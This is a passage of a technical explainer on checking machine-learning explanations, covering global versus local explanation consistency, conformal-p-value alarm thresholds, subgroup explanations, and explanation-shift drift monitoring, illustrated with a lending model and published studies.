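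The polynomial-time result for global sets also treats a fixed dataset as the whole population. Suppose a model declines only applicants who are both self-employed and new to the country, and nobody in the dataset is both. The model approves everyone in the dataset, so an explanation that lists no features has a relevance of 100%. If the two features were independent and each applied to half of applicants, its relevance would be 62.5%. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* warns about sparse data because explanations computed from it can miss interactions like this one.

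That paper's own method queries the model on artificial inputs, choosing each feature's value independently and giving every value some chance of appearing. This also helps it find features that matter only in combination. In one test, one feature was informative alone, while the others were informative only when all of them were known. A greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, stopped after picking the single feature in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features. The paper's method found the full set in all 40 of its runs.

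The method guarantees that its result is probably within ε of the best possible relevance. The experiments set ε to 0.35, which makes the guarantee weak because relevance for yes/no decisions can't fall below 0.5. They also used 100 times fewer queries than the proof requires. The gaps on real datasets were much smaller than ε, at most 0.004, but this is experimental evidence and not part of the proof. On the five datasets in the main comparison, with at most 20 features and explanations limited to five of them, runs took 4 to 41 minutes. With about 60 features, they took several hours.

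On a German credit dataset, the best three-feature explanation used checking-account status, loan duration and savings. Its relevance was about 75%, so applicants who match on all three still get a different decision about a quarter of the time. That figure assumes the features are independent, which isn't true of real applicants. Some of the feature combinations used to calculate it may never occur, as with shuffled rows in permutation importance.

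### How long a complete explanation can get

Monotonicity is only one property of a model. An explanation that stays close to the model's output everywhere may have to be very long. Rao considers models with d inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. To stay within δ of the model everywhere, an explanation needs at most about

(L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits

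for a fixed number of inputs. The explanation behind this bound cuts the input space into small cubes and records one output for each. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, it takes 64 cubes for two inputs and about a trillion for ten.

This is an upper limit, so an explanation may be shorter. The lending model's formula has three terms, and a similar formula for ten features, with one bend per feature, would need only about 20.

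Rao also gives a lower limit on the explanation's length and concludes from it that exponential growth is unavoidable. As stated, the limit applies to every model that meets the condition on L. That can't be right, because a model that always outputs zero meets the condition and has a very short explanation. The formula also gives a length that grows roughly in proportion to d, rather than exponentially.

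A counting argument shows that, in the worst case, the length of an explanation does grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If we divide the input space into m^d cubes and give the model a small bump in each one, pointing either up or down, there are 2^(m^d) possible models. If every bump is taller than δ, no explanation can be within δ of two of these models, so each model needs a different one. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so some of the models need explanations of at least m^d bits. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, we can use m = 4, so some models with ten inputs need at least 4^10 bits, or about a million. No method can guarantee short, accurate explanations for all such models, but a model with a simple structure may still have one.

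The limit is less severe if we require only a small average error and the data lie near a surface with fewer dimensions. In Rao's example, the data have 1,000 features but lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. But the explanation may be badly wrong for inputs away from the surface, such as an applicant whose features don't follow the usual correlations.

### What a proof leaves open

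Covariate shift doesn't affect a proof within its range. "Higher income raises the score" holds between z = −3 and z = 3 however the mix of applicants changes. The lender can turn this into a deployment guarantee by checking each applicant's income and using the explanation only when it is in the range. About 0.27% of the usual applicants would fall outside the range, compared with about 2.3% at the branch where incomes are one standard deviation higher.

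The proof doesn't show whether the explanation holds outside the range. Kumar chose ranges that include 7,289 of the 7,291 sites, but the strength of shaking in them goes only from 0.33 to 0.57 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity). The proofs therefore don't cover stronger earthquakes, when people might most need the model.

Like a test, a proof applies to only one version of the model. If the lender recalculates the average income used to compute z, the same range in z covers different salaries. Even rounding can matter, because XGBoost stores numbers with 32 bits while the solver uses exact arithmetic. Kumar therefore matched the rounding and ran every counterexample through the real model.

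Finally, a proven behaviour may be undesirable. If most incomes above z = 3 are typing errors, capping income to make the lending model monotonic would make its decisions worse. For a version of the pneumonia model without pair terms, a verifier could correctly prove that asthma lowers the predicted risk for every patient, which is the pattern that made the model dangerous to use.

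## Checking one case against the global explanation

Once the model is in use, the lender can compare each new application with the summary "score ≈ 2z + t; income matters most, and higher income raises the score". A mismatch can be harmless, because a local explanation can differ considerably from the global one even when both are correct.

### Differences and contradictions

An applicant with z = 0.1 and t = 2 has SHAP values of about 0.2 for income and 2 for tenure. Tenure matters more for this applicant, but the global explanation "income matters most" is still true because it describes an average over many applicants. A single case can contradict a global explanation only if the explanation makes a claim about every case. For example, if "higher income raises the score" is read as a general rule, one applicant whose score falls as income rises refutes it.

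Some rules sound general but describe only past cases. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) builds rules that match a credit model's predictions "on past data". *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives an example in which the model predicted high risk for all 700 previous cases that met a rule's conditions. If the model predicts low risk for the 701st such case, the statement about the 700 is still true. The new case contradicts the rule only if the rule is read as a claim about future applicants, as many readers would read it. The 700 cases are also weaker evidence about future applicants than 700 held-out cases would be, because the algorithm searched for a rule with no exceptions among them.

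Other rules allow exceptions. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that "over 85% of the 2000 people" who met two conditions "were predicted to default". Nearly 300 of those people could be exceptions, so one more would not refute the rule, though a rise in the rate of exceptions would matter. Rules that allow exceptions also cover more people. With 1,000 credit records, a typical rule covered about 156 when the researchers required 85% agreement, and 30 when they allowed no exceptions.

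Rules that hold in a dataset often fail outside it. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, studied a method that checks its rules only against the rows of a database. On census data, 97.4% of its rules had exceptions among all possible combinations of feature values, as did about 87% of the rules from Anchors, another rule-based method. To find an exception to "10 open accounts always lead to a denial", their system keeps the number of accounts at 10, varies the other features and looks for an approval. Some of these combinations may never occur in a real person, so the share of rules with exceptions among real people may be lower than 97.4%.

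### Need the two explanations agree?

Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, write that there is "no inherent expectation" for a global explanation to align with a local one. Their method takes rules from the branches of a model's decision trees. A global explanation can use rules from any branch, but a local one uses only the branch that the case followed in each tree. A model with 100 trees of depth six has up to 6,400 complete branches, of which the case follows 100.

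The global and local explanations can therefore use different features without contradicting each other. In one example, the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The global rule uses age, capital gains and working hours, while the local rule uses marital relationship, education, occupation and working hours. One person could satisfy both rules. A person who met the global rule's conditions would contradict it if the model placed them in the lower income group.

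Takemura and Inoue are right that different wording is no cause for alarm. But both explanations describe the same model, which limits how far their predictions can differ. Fossemò and colleagues define a local explanation on a ball around the case. Suppose that ball lies inside the region the global explanation covers, the summary is within 0.1 of the model's score everywhere in the region, and the local explanation is within 0.05 everywhere in the ball. Then, for every x in the ball,

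|summary(x) − local explanation(x)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15

If they differ by more than this, at least one of the two error limits is wrong. This conclusion doesn't follow if the limits are only averages or if the case lies outside the region.

The slopes can differ even when the predictions are close. Two straight lines that stay within 0.15 of each other across a ball of radius r can differ in slope by up to 0.15/r. When r = 0.1, the difference can be as large as 1.5, so one explanation could give income a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5.

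### Four checks on one applicant

Suppose an applicant has z = 5 and t = 1. The lender can check the output, the direction of income's effect and the ranking of the features. It can also compare the size of income's contribution with what the summary implies.

| Check | Summary | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Score of 11 | Score of 5 | Gap of 6 |
| Direction | Higher income raises the score | Raising z to 5.1 lowers the score by 0.1 | Contradiction |
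| Ranking | Income first | Income first (4, against 1 for tenure) | No alarm |
| Income's contribution | 10 | About 4 | Gap of about 6 |

The output check is the cheapest. It takes one run of the model and no local explanation.

The sign of the SHAP value is a poor guide for the direction check. Income's SHAP value at z = 5 is +4 because the applicant scores higher than an otherwise identical person with average income. It stays positive until about z = 9, although the score falls as income rises above z = 3. *VARSHAP* (2025) warns that SHAP values may represent average effects instead of local sensitivity. Changing the applicant's income and running the model again is safer. The size of the change matters, because at z = 2.9, adding 0.1 raises the score by 0.2 but adding 1 lowers it by 0.7. With decision trees, a very small change usually has no effect, so a realistic pay rise is a sensible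 choice.

The ranking check misses the problem. With t = 1, income still ranks first until about z = 8, where the summary is wrong by 15 points. The check also flags many ordinary applicants. Tenure has the larger SHAP value whenever |t| > 2|z|, which is true of about 29.5% of the reference population. The global ranking also depends on how the analyst summarises the local values. When Okeson and colleagues let developers compare rankings based on different summary statistics, the developers became less certain that they understood the model.

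The contribution check needs a SHAP value for the summary as well as for the model. For a linear formula, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives

contribution of feature j = coefficient of j × (value of j − average value of j)

The summary therefore implies a contribution of 2 × (5 − 0) = 10 for income. Apart from a small constant, the signed gaps for all the features add up to the output gap. Here income accounts for the whole gap of 6, so the output check would have been enough. But if income contributed 2 points less than the summary implies and tenure 2 points more, the score would match the summary, and only the contribution check would show a problem.

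### Setting the threshold

Income's gap is close to zero for nearly all the lender's usual applicants. It exceeds 0.27 only for the 0.1% whose z is above 3.09, so a gap of 6 stands out.

Real models rarely fit their summaries this well, and even models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. Thackshanaramana compared pairs of models that gave the same yes/no prediction, 93,510 comparisons in all across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them the two models' feature rankings differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Disagreement was more common between models of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one. Two models can give the same yes/no answer with different underlying probabilities, so part of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. Either way, a linear summary of a tree-based model can have sizeable gaps on ordinary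 cases, and the lender should measure those gaps before choosing a threshold:

1. Set aside reference cases that nobody used to train the model or to write the summary.
2. For each case, compute the contribution that the summary implies and the model's SHAP value, and record the gap.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, such as 0.1%.
4. For each new applicant, compute the gap in the same way and compare it with the recorded gaps.
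5. Flag the applicant if the p-value below is at most α.

With n held-out cases, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of held-out gaps at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

This is a conformal p-value, which *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies as a way to detect outliers. For the applicant with z = 5, a set of 10,000 held-out cases almost certainly contains no gap as large as 6. The p-value is then 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, and the lender flags the case.

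Steps 2 and 4 should use the same background rows. The average income of 100 random rows typically differs from the true average by about 0.1, which shifts income's SHAP value by about 0.2, nearly as much as the threshold of 0.27. The shift cancels if the analyst also uses the average of those rows in the summary's formula.

At α = 0.1%, the lender should expect about 100 false alarms per 100,000 applicants from the reference population. The actual rate depends on which cases happen to be in the held-out set. Bates and colleagues report that it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. This gives:

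| Held-out cases | Expected false alarms per 100,000 | Range for 90% of held-out sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 to 299 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 54 to 157 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 84 to 117 |

The formula assumes that gaps vary continuously. In the lending model, nearly all gaps are equal, so the rate can't exceed about 135 per 100,000, the share of usual applicants with z above 3.

A lender with an unlucky held-out set gets too many alarms for as long as it uses that set. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the p-values valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 held-out cases, the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.1% to 0.46%, so the lender would need about 4,600 cases to be able to flag anyone at α = 0.1%.

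Using more checks can also produce more false alarms. Separate thresholds for 20 features, each with a 0.1% false alarm rate, could produce up to 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 applicants. One remedy is to score each applicant only by their largest gap.

A lender that reviews many applicants together may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method, does this with conformal p-values. But with 100,000 applicants, 10,000 held-out cases and a limit of 10%, the procedure flags either nobody or at least 100 people, so it would miss a single applicant with z = 5.

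Errors in the held-out data can also hide real problems. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 held-out cases have mistyped incomes and gaps above 6. The p-value for z = 5 becomes 21/10,001, or 0.21%, and the lender no longer flags the case. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) describes how outliers in the held-out data usually make the test too cautious.

"False alarm" here means only that the applicant came from the reference population. In the lending model, all 100 of these applicants have incomes above z = 3.09, and the summary is still wrong about them.

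### Does the input resemble the reference data?

An unfamiliar input can still produce a small gap. Suppose someone enters tenure in months instead of years, and the model receives t = 8. The model is linear in tenure, so the gap stays near zero, although no reference applicant looks like this. The summary describes the model correctly, but the score may be meaningless.

The lender therefore needs a separate test of the input. A simple test measures the distance from the new applicant to the nearest reference applicants and applies the same p-value formula to distances instead of gaps. The analyst should measure distances to one set of reference applicants and use another set to choose the threshold, because an applicant's distance to a set that includes them is misleadingly small. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* used such a detector, based on the 15 nearest records, with the threshold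 set to flag about 10% of real records. It flagged 10.1% of a fresh set of real records and 35.9% of the artificial records that LIME generated.

With many features, one odd value may add little to the total distance, so checking whether each important feature is within its usual range also helps. If the gap test and the distance test each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, together they flag at most 200 usual applicants per 100,000.

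The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. A familiar input can have a large gap if the summary leaves out something that affects ordinary applicants.

### Subgroup explanations

Suppose the lender's model gives income only half its usual effect for self-employed applicants, who make up 5% of applicants and have the same spread of incomes as everyone else. For most of them the score is z + t, so the summary 2z + t is wrong by |z|. If the lender flags output gaps above 0.27, it now flags about 4,000 of every 100,000 usual applicants, nearly all of them self-employed.

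If the lender raises the threshold to about 2.4, only 0.1% of cases exceed it. This removes most of the alarms but makes the check less sensitive for everybody. An employed applicant with z = 3.7, for example, has a gap of 2.1 and would now pass. The summary is still wrong about the self-employed, but the lender no longer notices. The lender should therefore also keep a fixed tolerance, such as a maximum gap of 0.1 between the summary and the score.

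A better solution is to give the self-employed their own summary, z + t. This shrinks their gaps without changing those of employed applicants. The threshold returns to about 0.27 and the number of false alarms to about 100.

Real subgroups are not always this easy to see. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for them automatically. Its example is a model that predicts a disease from age and family history. Age matters more overall, but the pattern varies by group. Both features matter for young people with a strong family history, only age matters for young or middle-aged people with little family history, and neither matters much for older people. If a young patient's local explanation gives family history a large role, that explanation differs from the global average but fits the first group.

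CohEx starts with random groups, computes local explanations using only the data in each group, regroups the cases so that explanations within a group are similar, and repeats the last two steps. Recomputing the explanations makes them depend less on how the model treats other groups. To test this, the researchers randomly changed the model's outputs outside each group and measured how much the explanations changed. In the disease example, CohEx's explanations changed by 0.005, compared with 0.016 to 0.101 for the five other methods.

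CohEx's groups were unstable. The researchers ran it repeatedly on the same data and compared the groupings on a scale where 100% means identical and 0% means no more agreement than chance. CohEx scored 41% on the disease example, 44% on bicycle rentals and 33% on handwritten digits. REPID, a method that divides the data with a decision tree, scored 47%, 100% and 100%. If the lender recomputed unstable groups every week, it could flag an applicant one week and pass an identical one the next. It should form the groups once, keep them fixed, and then set a threshold for each using cases that it didn't use to form them.

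Small groups also need enough held-out cases. Of 10,000 applicants, only about 500 would be self-employed, so the smallest possible p-value for that group is 1/501, or 0.2%. At α = 0.1%, the check could never flag a self-employed applicant. The group needs at least 999 held-out cases, which means about 20,000 in total. The input test is still necessary, because CohEx assigns every case to the nearest group, however far away it is.

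### Can outsiders check a local explanation?

A gap between a global and a local explanation may mean that the local one is wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders such as applicants or a regulator could find out. In their setup, a local explanation consists of a region around the case and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. An auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and local explanation for each, but can't run the model on other inputs. The auditor wants to know how many explanations have an error rate above some limit within their regions.

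To judge an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from its region. If a region contains a share λ of the population, a sample of n cases will include about nλ from it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ for the smallest region. With too few cases, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and some explanations.

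These regions can be extremely small. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For any point on the outer sphere and any explanation that uses a straight boundary inside a ball, either the explanation is wrong for at least 1/6 of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That maximum is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

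Curved boundaries make this example unusually hard, and a simpler model may allow larger regions. The result shows that collecting decisions and explanations from applicants may never be enough to check some kinds of explanation, and that an auditor may need access to the model. It doesn't show that the SHAP value of 4 is unreliable, because the framework doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region or a local classifier.

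### When the lender checks its own explanations

The lender can run its model on any number of made-up neighbours of an applicant, but it has to decide what they should look like. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tests how much this choice matters for surrogates fitted around a single case.

One experiment used a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. The study picked 50 inputs for which the network gave the two crescents nearly equal probabilities. For each input, it fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random neighbours and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.0536 across all the test points, but 0.1094 across the 4.3% of them that were close to the input. At the input itself, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Surrogates may do better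 farther from the network's decision boundary, but borderline applicants are often the ones who want an explanation.

Another experiment used linear surrogates to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 census records. It fitted them with LIME's procedure but varied how the neighbours were generated. The baseline drew complete records from the 150 nearest in the training data.

| How the study generated neighbours | Cases in which the top feature changed | Squared disagreement with the model |
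|---|---|---|
| Complete records, drawn again | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical features shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical features shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All features shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own method | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

A fresh random draw alone changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling changed it about twice as often, yet the surrogates matched the forest almost equally well. A good fidelity score therefore doesn't show that a surrogate's ranking is the only reasonable one. LIME's own method changed the ranking most and fitted worst, but it differed from the baseline in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

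Before treating a gap as a fact about the model, the lender should repeat the local explanation with a new random draw and see whether the gap remains. Computing the held-out gaps with the same method and settings also helps, because the threshold then allows for ordinary noise. However, a noisier method raises the threshold, so the check misses smaller contradictions.

Fitting a surrogate to real neighbours avoids impossible inputs, but an unfamiliar applicant's nearest neighbours can be too different to show how the model behaves for that applicant. With 10,000 reference applicants, most of the 150 nearest to z = 5 have incomes below z = 3. A surrogate fitted to them would mostly reflect the slope of 2 in that range, so it would agree with the summary and miss the contradiction at z = 5. Running the model at z = 5 and z = 5.1 would show that the score falls as income rises.

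## Monitoring explanations across batches of new data

A change too small to notice in a single case can be obvious across a thousand. Organisations that run models therefore often group new cases into batches, by the hour or month, and compare each batch with the reference data. This comparison can include explanations.

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues give an early example in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. Their model predicts the duration of hospital procedures, using a dataset of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They trained it on the first year of data and simulated deployment on the next three.

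### Explaining the model's errors

Lundberg and colleagues computed SHAP values for the model's loss, which here is the squared error of each prediction. A negative value means that knowing the feature reduced the error on that procedure, and a positive value means that it increased the error. A SHAP monitoring plot shows one feature's values in order of time. The plots exposed three problems:

- The researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the deployment. The model's overall error gave no sign of this, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly.
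- The plot for general anaesthesia had a spike soon after deployment began. A temporary fault in the configuration of the electronic medical records had caused it, and nobody had noticed the fault before.
- Knowing whether a procedure involved atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first. It gradually became less useful and eventually increased the error, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment for the disorder takes.

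Some invented numbers show how a fault can barely change the overall error. Suppose that procedures in room 6 last an hour longer than similar ones elsewhere, that the model has learned this, and that its average squared error is 4 (in hours squared). Rooms 6 and 13 each handle 2% of procedures. After the swap, the model is wrong by an extra hour on 4% of procedures, which raises its average squared error by only 0.04. Nobody would notice this rise, because an average over 1,000 procedures varies by about 0.18 by chance if the errors follow a bell curve. But for procedures labelled "room 6", the feature's average contribution to the loss changes from −1 to +1.

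These plots require the true outcomes. A hospital soon learns how long a procedure took, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Someone also has to review the plots. If each of 2,185 plots had a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the reviewer would have about 22 false alarms to check that month. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) proposes a hypothesis test to identify which features are involved when a model gets worse. The test uses the model's loss, so it also requires the true outcomes.

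*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes this kind of monitoring from monitoring before predictions reach users. At that stage, nobody can measure accuracy yet, but an analyst can still explain the predictions and check whether the explanations have changed.

### Comparing feature rankings

One way to do this is to compare feature rankings. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial service that ranks the features by importance in the training data, ranks them again in the new data, and compares the two orders. Let a(f) be the importance of feature f in the training data, f₁, f₂, … the features in their training order, and f′₁, f′₂, … the features in their new order. The service computes a score called NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain):

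DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

NDCG is 1 if the order of the features has not changed, and the service raises an alarm if the score drops below 0.9. Nigenda and colleagues chose NDCG so that an important feature's fall in rank would count for more than an equal fall by a minor one.

In the lending model, average SHAP values are about 1.6 for income and 0.8 for tenure. Among the staff of a single employer, whose incomes vary less, tenure ranks first. The lender would therefore get an alarm:

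NDCG = (0.8/1 + 1.6/1.585) / (1.6/1 + 0.8/1.585) ≈ 0.86

New data change NDCG only if they change the order of the features. If every new applicant had z = 5, income's average SHAP value would rise from 1.6 to 4, but income would still rank first. NDCG would be exactly 1, even though "higher income raises the score" would be false for every applicant.

With many features, even a large change in the order may not trigger an alarm. Suppose ten features have importances of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. If the most important feature falls to last place and the others each move up one, NDCG is still about 0.94. Reversing the whole ranking gives 0.67. The score can drop that low more easily with fewer features. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* has an example with three features (class rank, grade point average and SAT score) in which reordering lowers NDCG to 0.69.

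AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Inspect Reports for Feature Attribute Drift in Production Models*. Existing customers can still use it.

### Training a classifier to tell explanations apart

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the whole distribution of SHAP values. They define explanation shift as a difference between this distribution on new data and on reference data. Their Explanation Shift Detector looks for such a difference as follows:

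1. Take reference cases that the model did not see in training, compute their SHAP values, and label these rows 0.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new batch in the same way, and label these rows 1.
3. Train a classifier on a random half of the rows to predict the label from the SHAP values alone.
4. Run the classifier on the other half and compute its AUC.
5. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, check which features' SHAP values the classifier relied on.

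The AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen reference case. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two sets perfectly.

At the lender's new branch, incomes follow the usual bell curve shifted up by one standard deviation. The AUC would be about 0.76, and the classifier would rely on income's SHAP values and ignore tenure's. The lender could learn this before any new borrowers had repaid or defaulted.

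### A change that no single input shows

The detector can also find changes that affect only how features vary together. Suppose a model computes x1·x2, and in the reference data both features are standard normal and independent. If we know only one of the features, the expected output is 0, because the other averages 0. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore

φ₁ = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})] = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(x1·x2 − 0) = x1·x2/2

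and the SHAP value of x2 is the same. Now suppose the correlation between the features rises from 0 to 0.2. Each feature keeps its own bell curve, so an analyst who checks them one at a time finds no change. But the average of x1·x2 equals the correlation, so the average SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.1.

Mougan and colleagues tested this with 50,000 points from each distribution and a tree-based model trained to predict x1·x2. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test detected no difference in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60) but did detect one in both sets of SHAP values (both p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

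Those p-values are tiny largely because the sample is large. The SHAP values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a rise of 0.1 in their average is modest, and a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart would reach an AUC of only about 0.55. That is about four standard errors above 0.5 with 1,000 test cases from each set, but with 100 from each it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

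An analyst could detect this shift without explanations. Each SHAP value is half the model's output, so comparing the outputs would work just as well. The analyst could also compute the correlation between x1 and x2 directly.

In another of the paper's examples, comparing outputs does not reveal a shift in the data. The model computes x1 + x2, with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges, the distribution of outputs stays the same, but the SHAP values of both features change. Checking each feature separately would also reveal this shift.

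### How the detector compared with simpler monitors

Mougan and colleagues compared their detector with seven other monitors in two tests. In the first, they trained a model to learn x1·x2 + x3, then gradually raised the correlation between x1 and x2. In the second, they trained models to predict income from the records of white people, then added a growing share of people from another ethnic group. The models did not use ethnicity as a feature. The table gives the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the shift.

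| Monitor | Changing correlation | New group, logistic regression model | New group, XGBoost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Shift Detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between predictions (Wasserstein) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on predictions | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Model's uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
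| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each input | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The simple test on each input failed when only the correlation changed, as expected, but it did as well as the Explanation Shift Detector when a new group appeared. The distance between predictions performed almost as well as the detector in both tests, and it takes much less compute because it requires no SHAP values. The detector's small advantage in the first test may come from x3, which adds variation to the predictions but not to the SHAP values of x1 and x2.

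The score of 0.18 for the classifier trained on inputs probably reflects the choice of classifier. The detector in this test was a logistic regression, which can only add up its inputs with fixed weights. If the input classifier was also a logistic regression, it couldn't detect a change in correlation. A more flexible classifier could, and so could a logistic regression with x1·x2 as an extra column.

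A high correlation in this table means a monitor's reading rises steadily with the size of the shift. It doesn't measure how small a shift the monitor can detect or how often the monitor raises a false alarm. The readings also depend on the model and the detector. When the researchers applied 42 combinations of model and detector to the same kind of shift, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. A lender that changes either one should therefore choose a new alarm threshold.

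### From California to other states

For a more realistic test, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian census records from 2014 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then ran the detector on records from 2018 for California, five other states and Puerto Rico.

The AUC for California in 2018 was closest to the baseline, which came from held-out Californian records from 2014. It was higher for the other places and highest for Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the difference. Place of birth is one of the model's inputs, so comparing that column alone would probably have revealed the difference. The detector adds evidence that the column affects this model's predictions.

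The places that stand out depend on what the model predicts. For a model that predicts whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, the detector's AUC was highest for Kansas. A monitor that compared only the inputs would not account for the model.

The test shows where explanations changed, which may not be where the model became less accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

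### Why explanations can't reveal more than the inputs

If the model, the background data and the other settings stay fixed, the same input always gets the same SHAP values, so we can write them as S(x), where S is a fixed function. If the new inputs have the same joint distribution as the reference inputs, including how the features vary together, then S(x) has the same distribution for both.

The same reasoning applies when there is a shift. Any classifier g of SHAP values also gives a classifier of inputs, because we can compute g(S(x)) from x. The best possible classifier of inputs is therefore at least as good as the best classifier of SHAP values.

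In practice, SHAP values can still make a shift easier to find. In the x1·x2 example, they already contain the product of the features, which a classifier trained on the inputs would have to learn. They also filter out changes that don't affect the model's predictions. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues added 1 to every value of a feature that was unrelated to the outcome. A test on the inputs detected the change, but the predictions and SHAP values showed no difference.

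This works only if S stays fixed. If the lender uses each new batch as its own background data, income's SHAP value at the branch where incomes are one standard deviation higher becomes about 2(z − 1) instead of 2z. Subtracting the new average cancels the shift, and the AUC falls to about 0.5. Mougan and colleagues overlook this in an appendix example. They subtract the new average from the new data and then state that the SHAP values have a different distribution, but by their own formula the distribution is the same.

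The choice of classifier also affects which changes the detector can find. For the single employer's staff, income's SHAP values have the same average as before but are less spread out. A logistic regression can't detect a difference in spread alone, so its AUC would be 0.5, even though NDCG raises an alarm. A classifier that could recognise values close to zero would have an AUC of about 0.76.

Logistic regression would also miss a new correlation between income and tenure. The lending model adds the two effects, so the distribution of each feature's SHAP values would stay the same. But if the correlation rose to 0.5, the standard deviation of the model's scores would rise from about 2.2 to 2.6. The lender should therefore compare the scores across batches as well as the explanations.

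A pure concept shift changes neither the inputs nor their SHAP values, so detecting one requires data on outcomes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tests for concept shift in fraud data by training a similar classifier to tell the training period from later periods, then adding the true fraud labels as an extra feature. Adding the labels didn't help the classifier separate the periods, so this test found no sign that the relation between the inputs and fraud had changed.

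### When only a few cases are unfamiliar

Suppose 1% of a batch has z = 5 and the other 99% are like the reference applicants. Even if the detector ranks every unfamiliar applicant above everyone else, it can only guess about the rest:

AUC = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505

Even without a shift, the AUC varies by chance. With n test cases from each set, its standard error is about √(1/(6n)), or 0.013 for n = 1,000, so an AUC of 0.505 could easily occur by chance. A real classifier would probably do worse, because it would have only a few unfamiliar cases to learn from.

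The next table assumes perfect separation and an alarm threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar cases at which the detector has a 50% chance of raising an alarm.

| Test cases from each set | Standard error of the AUC | Share needed for an even chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.4% |

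Averages hide these applicants too. Income's average SHAP value would rise only from 1.60 to 1.62, and NDCG would stay at 1. Swapped labels in two operating rooms can go unnoticed in a model's overall error for the same reason.

The batch contains enough evidence to detect the problem. A case-level threshold that flags one in 1,000 reference applicants would flag all ten applicants with z = 5. Without a shift, ten or more flags would occur in only about one batch in nine million. A lender worried about small groups of unusual applicants should count the flagged cases in each batch as well as compute the AUC.

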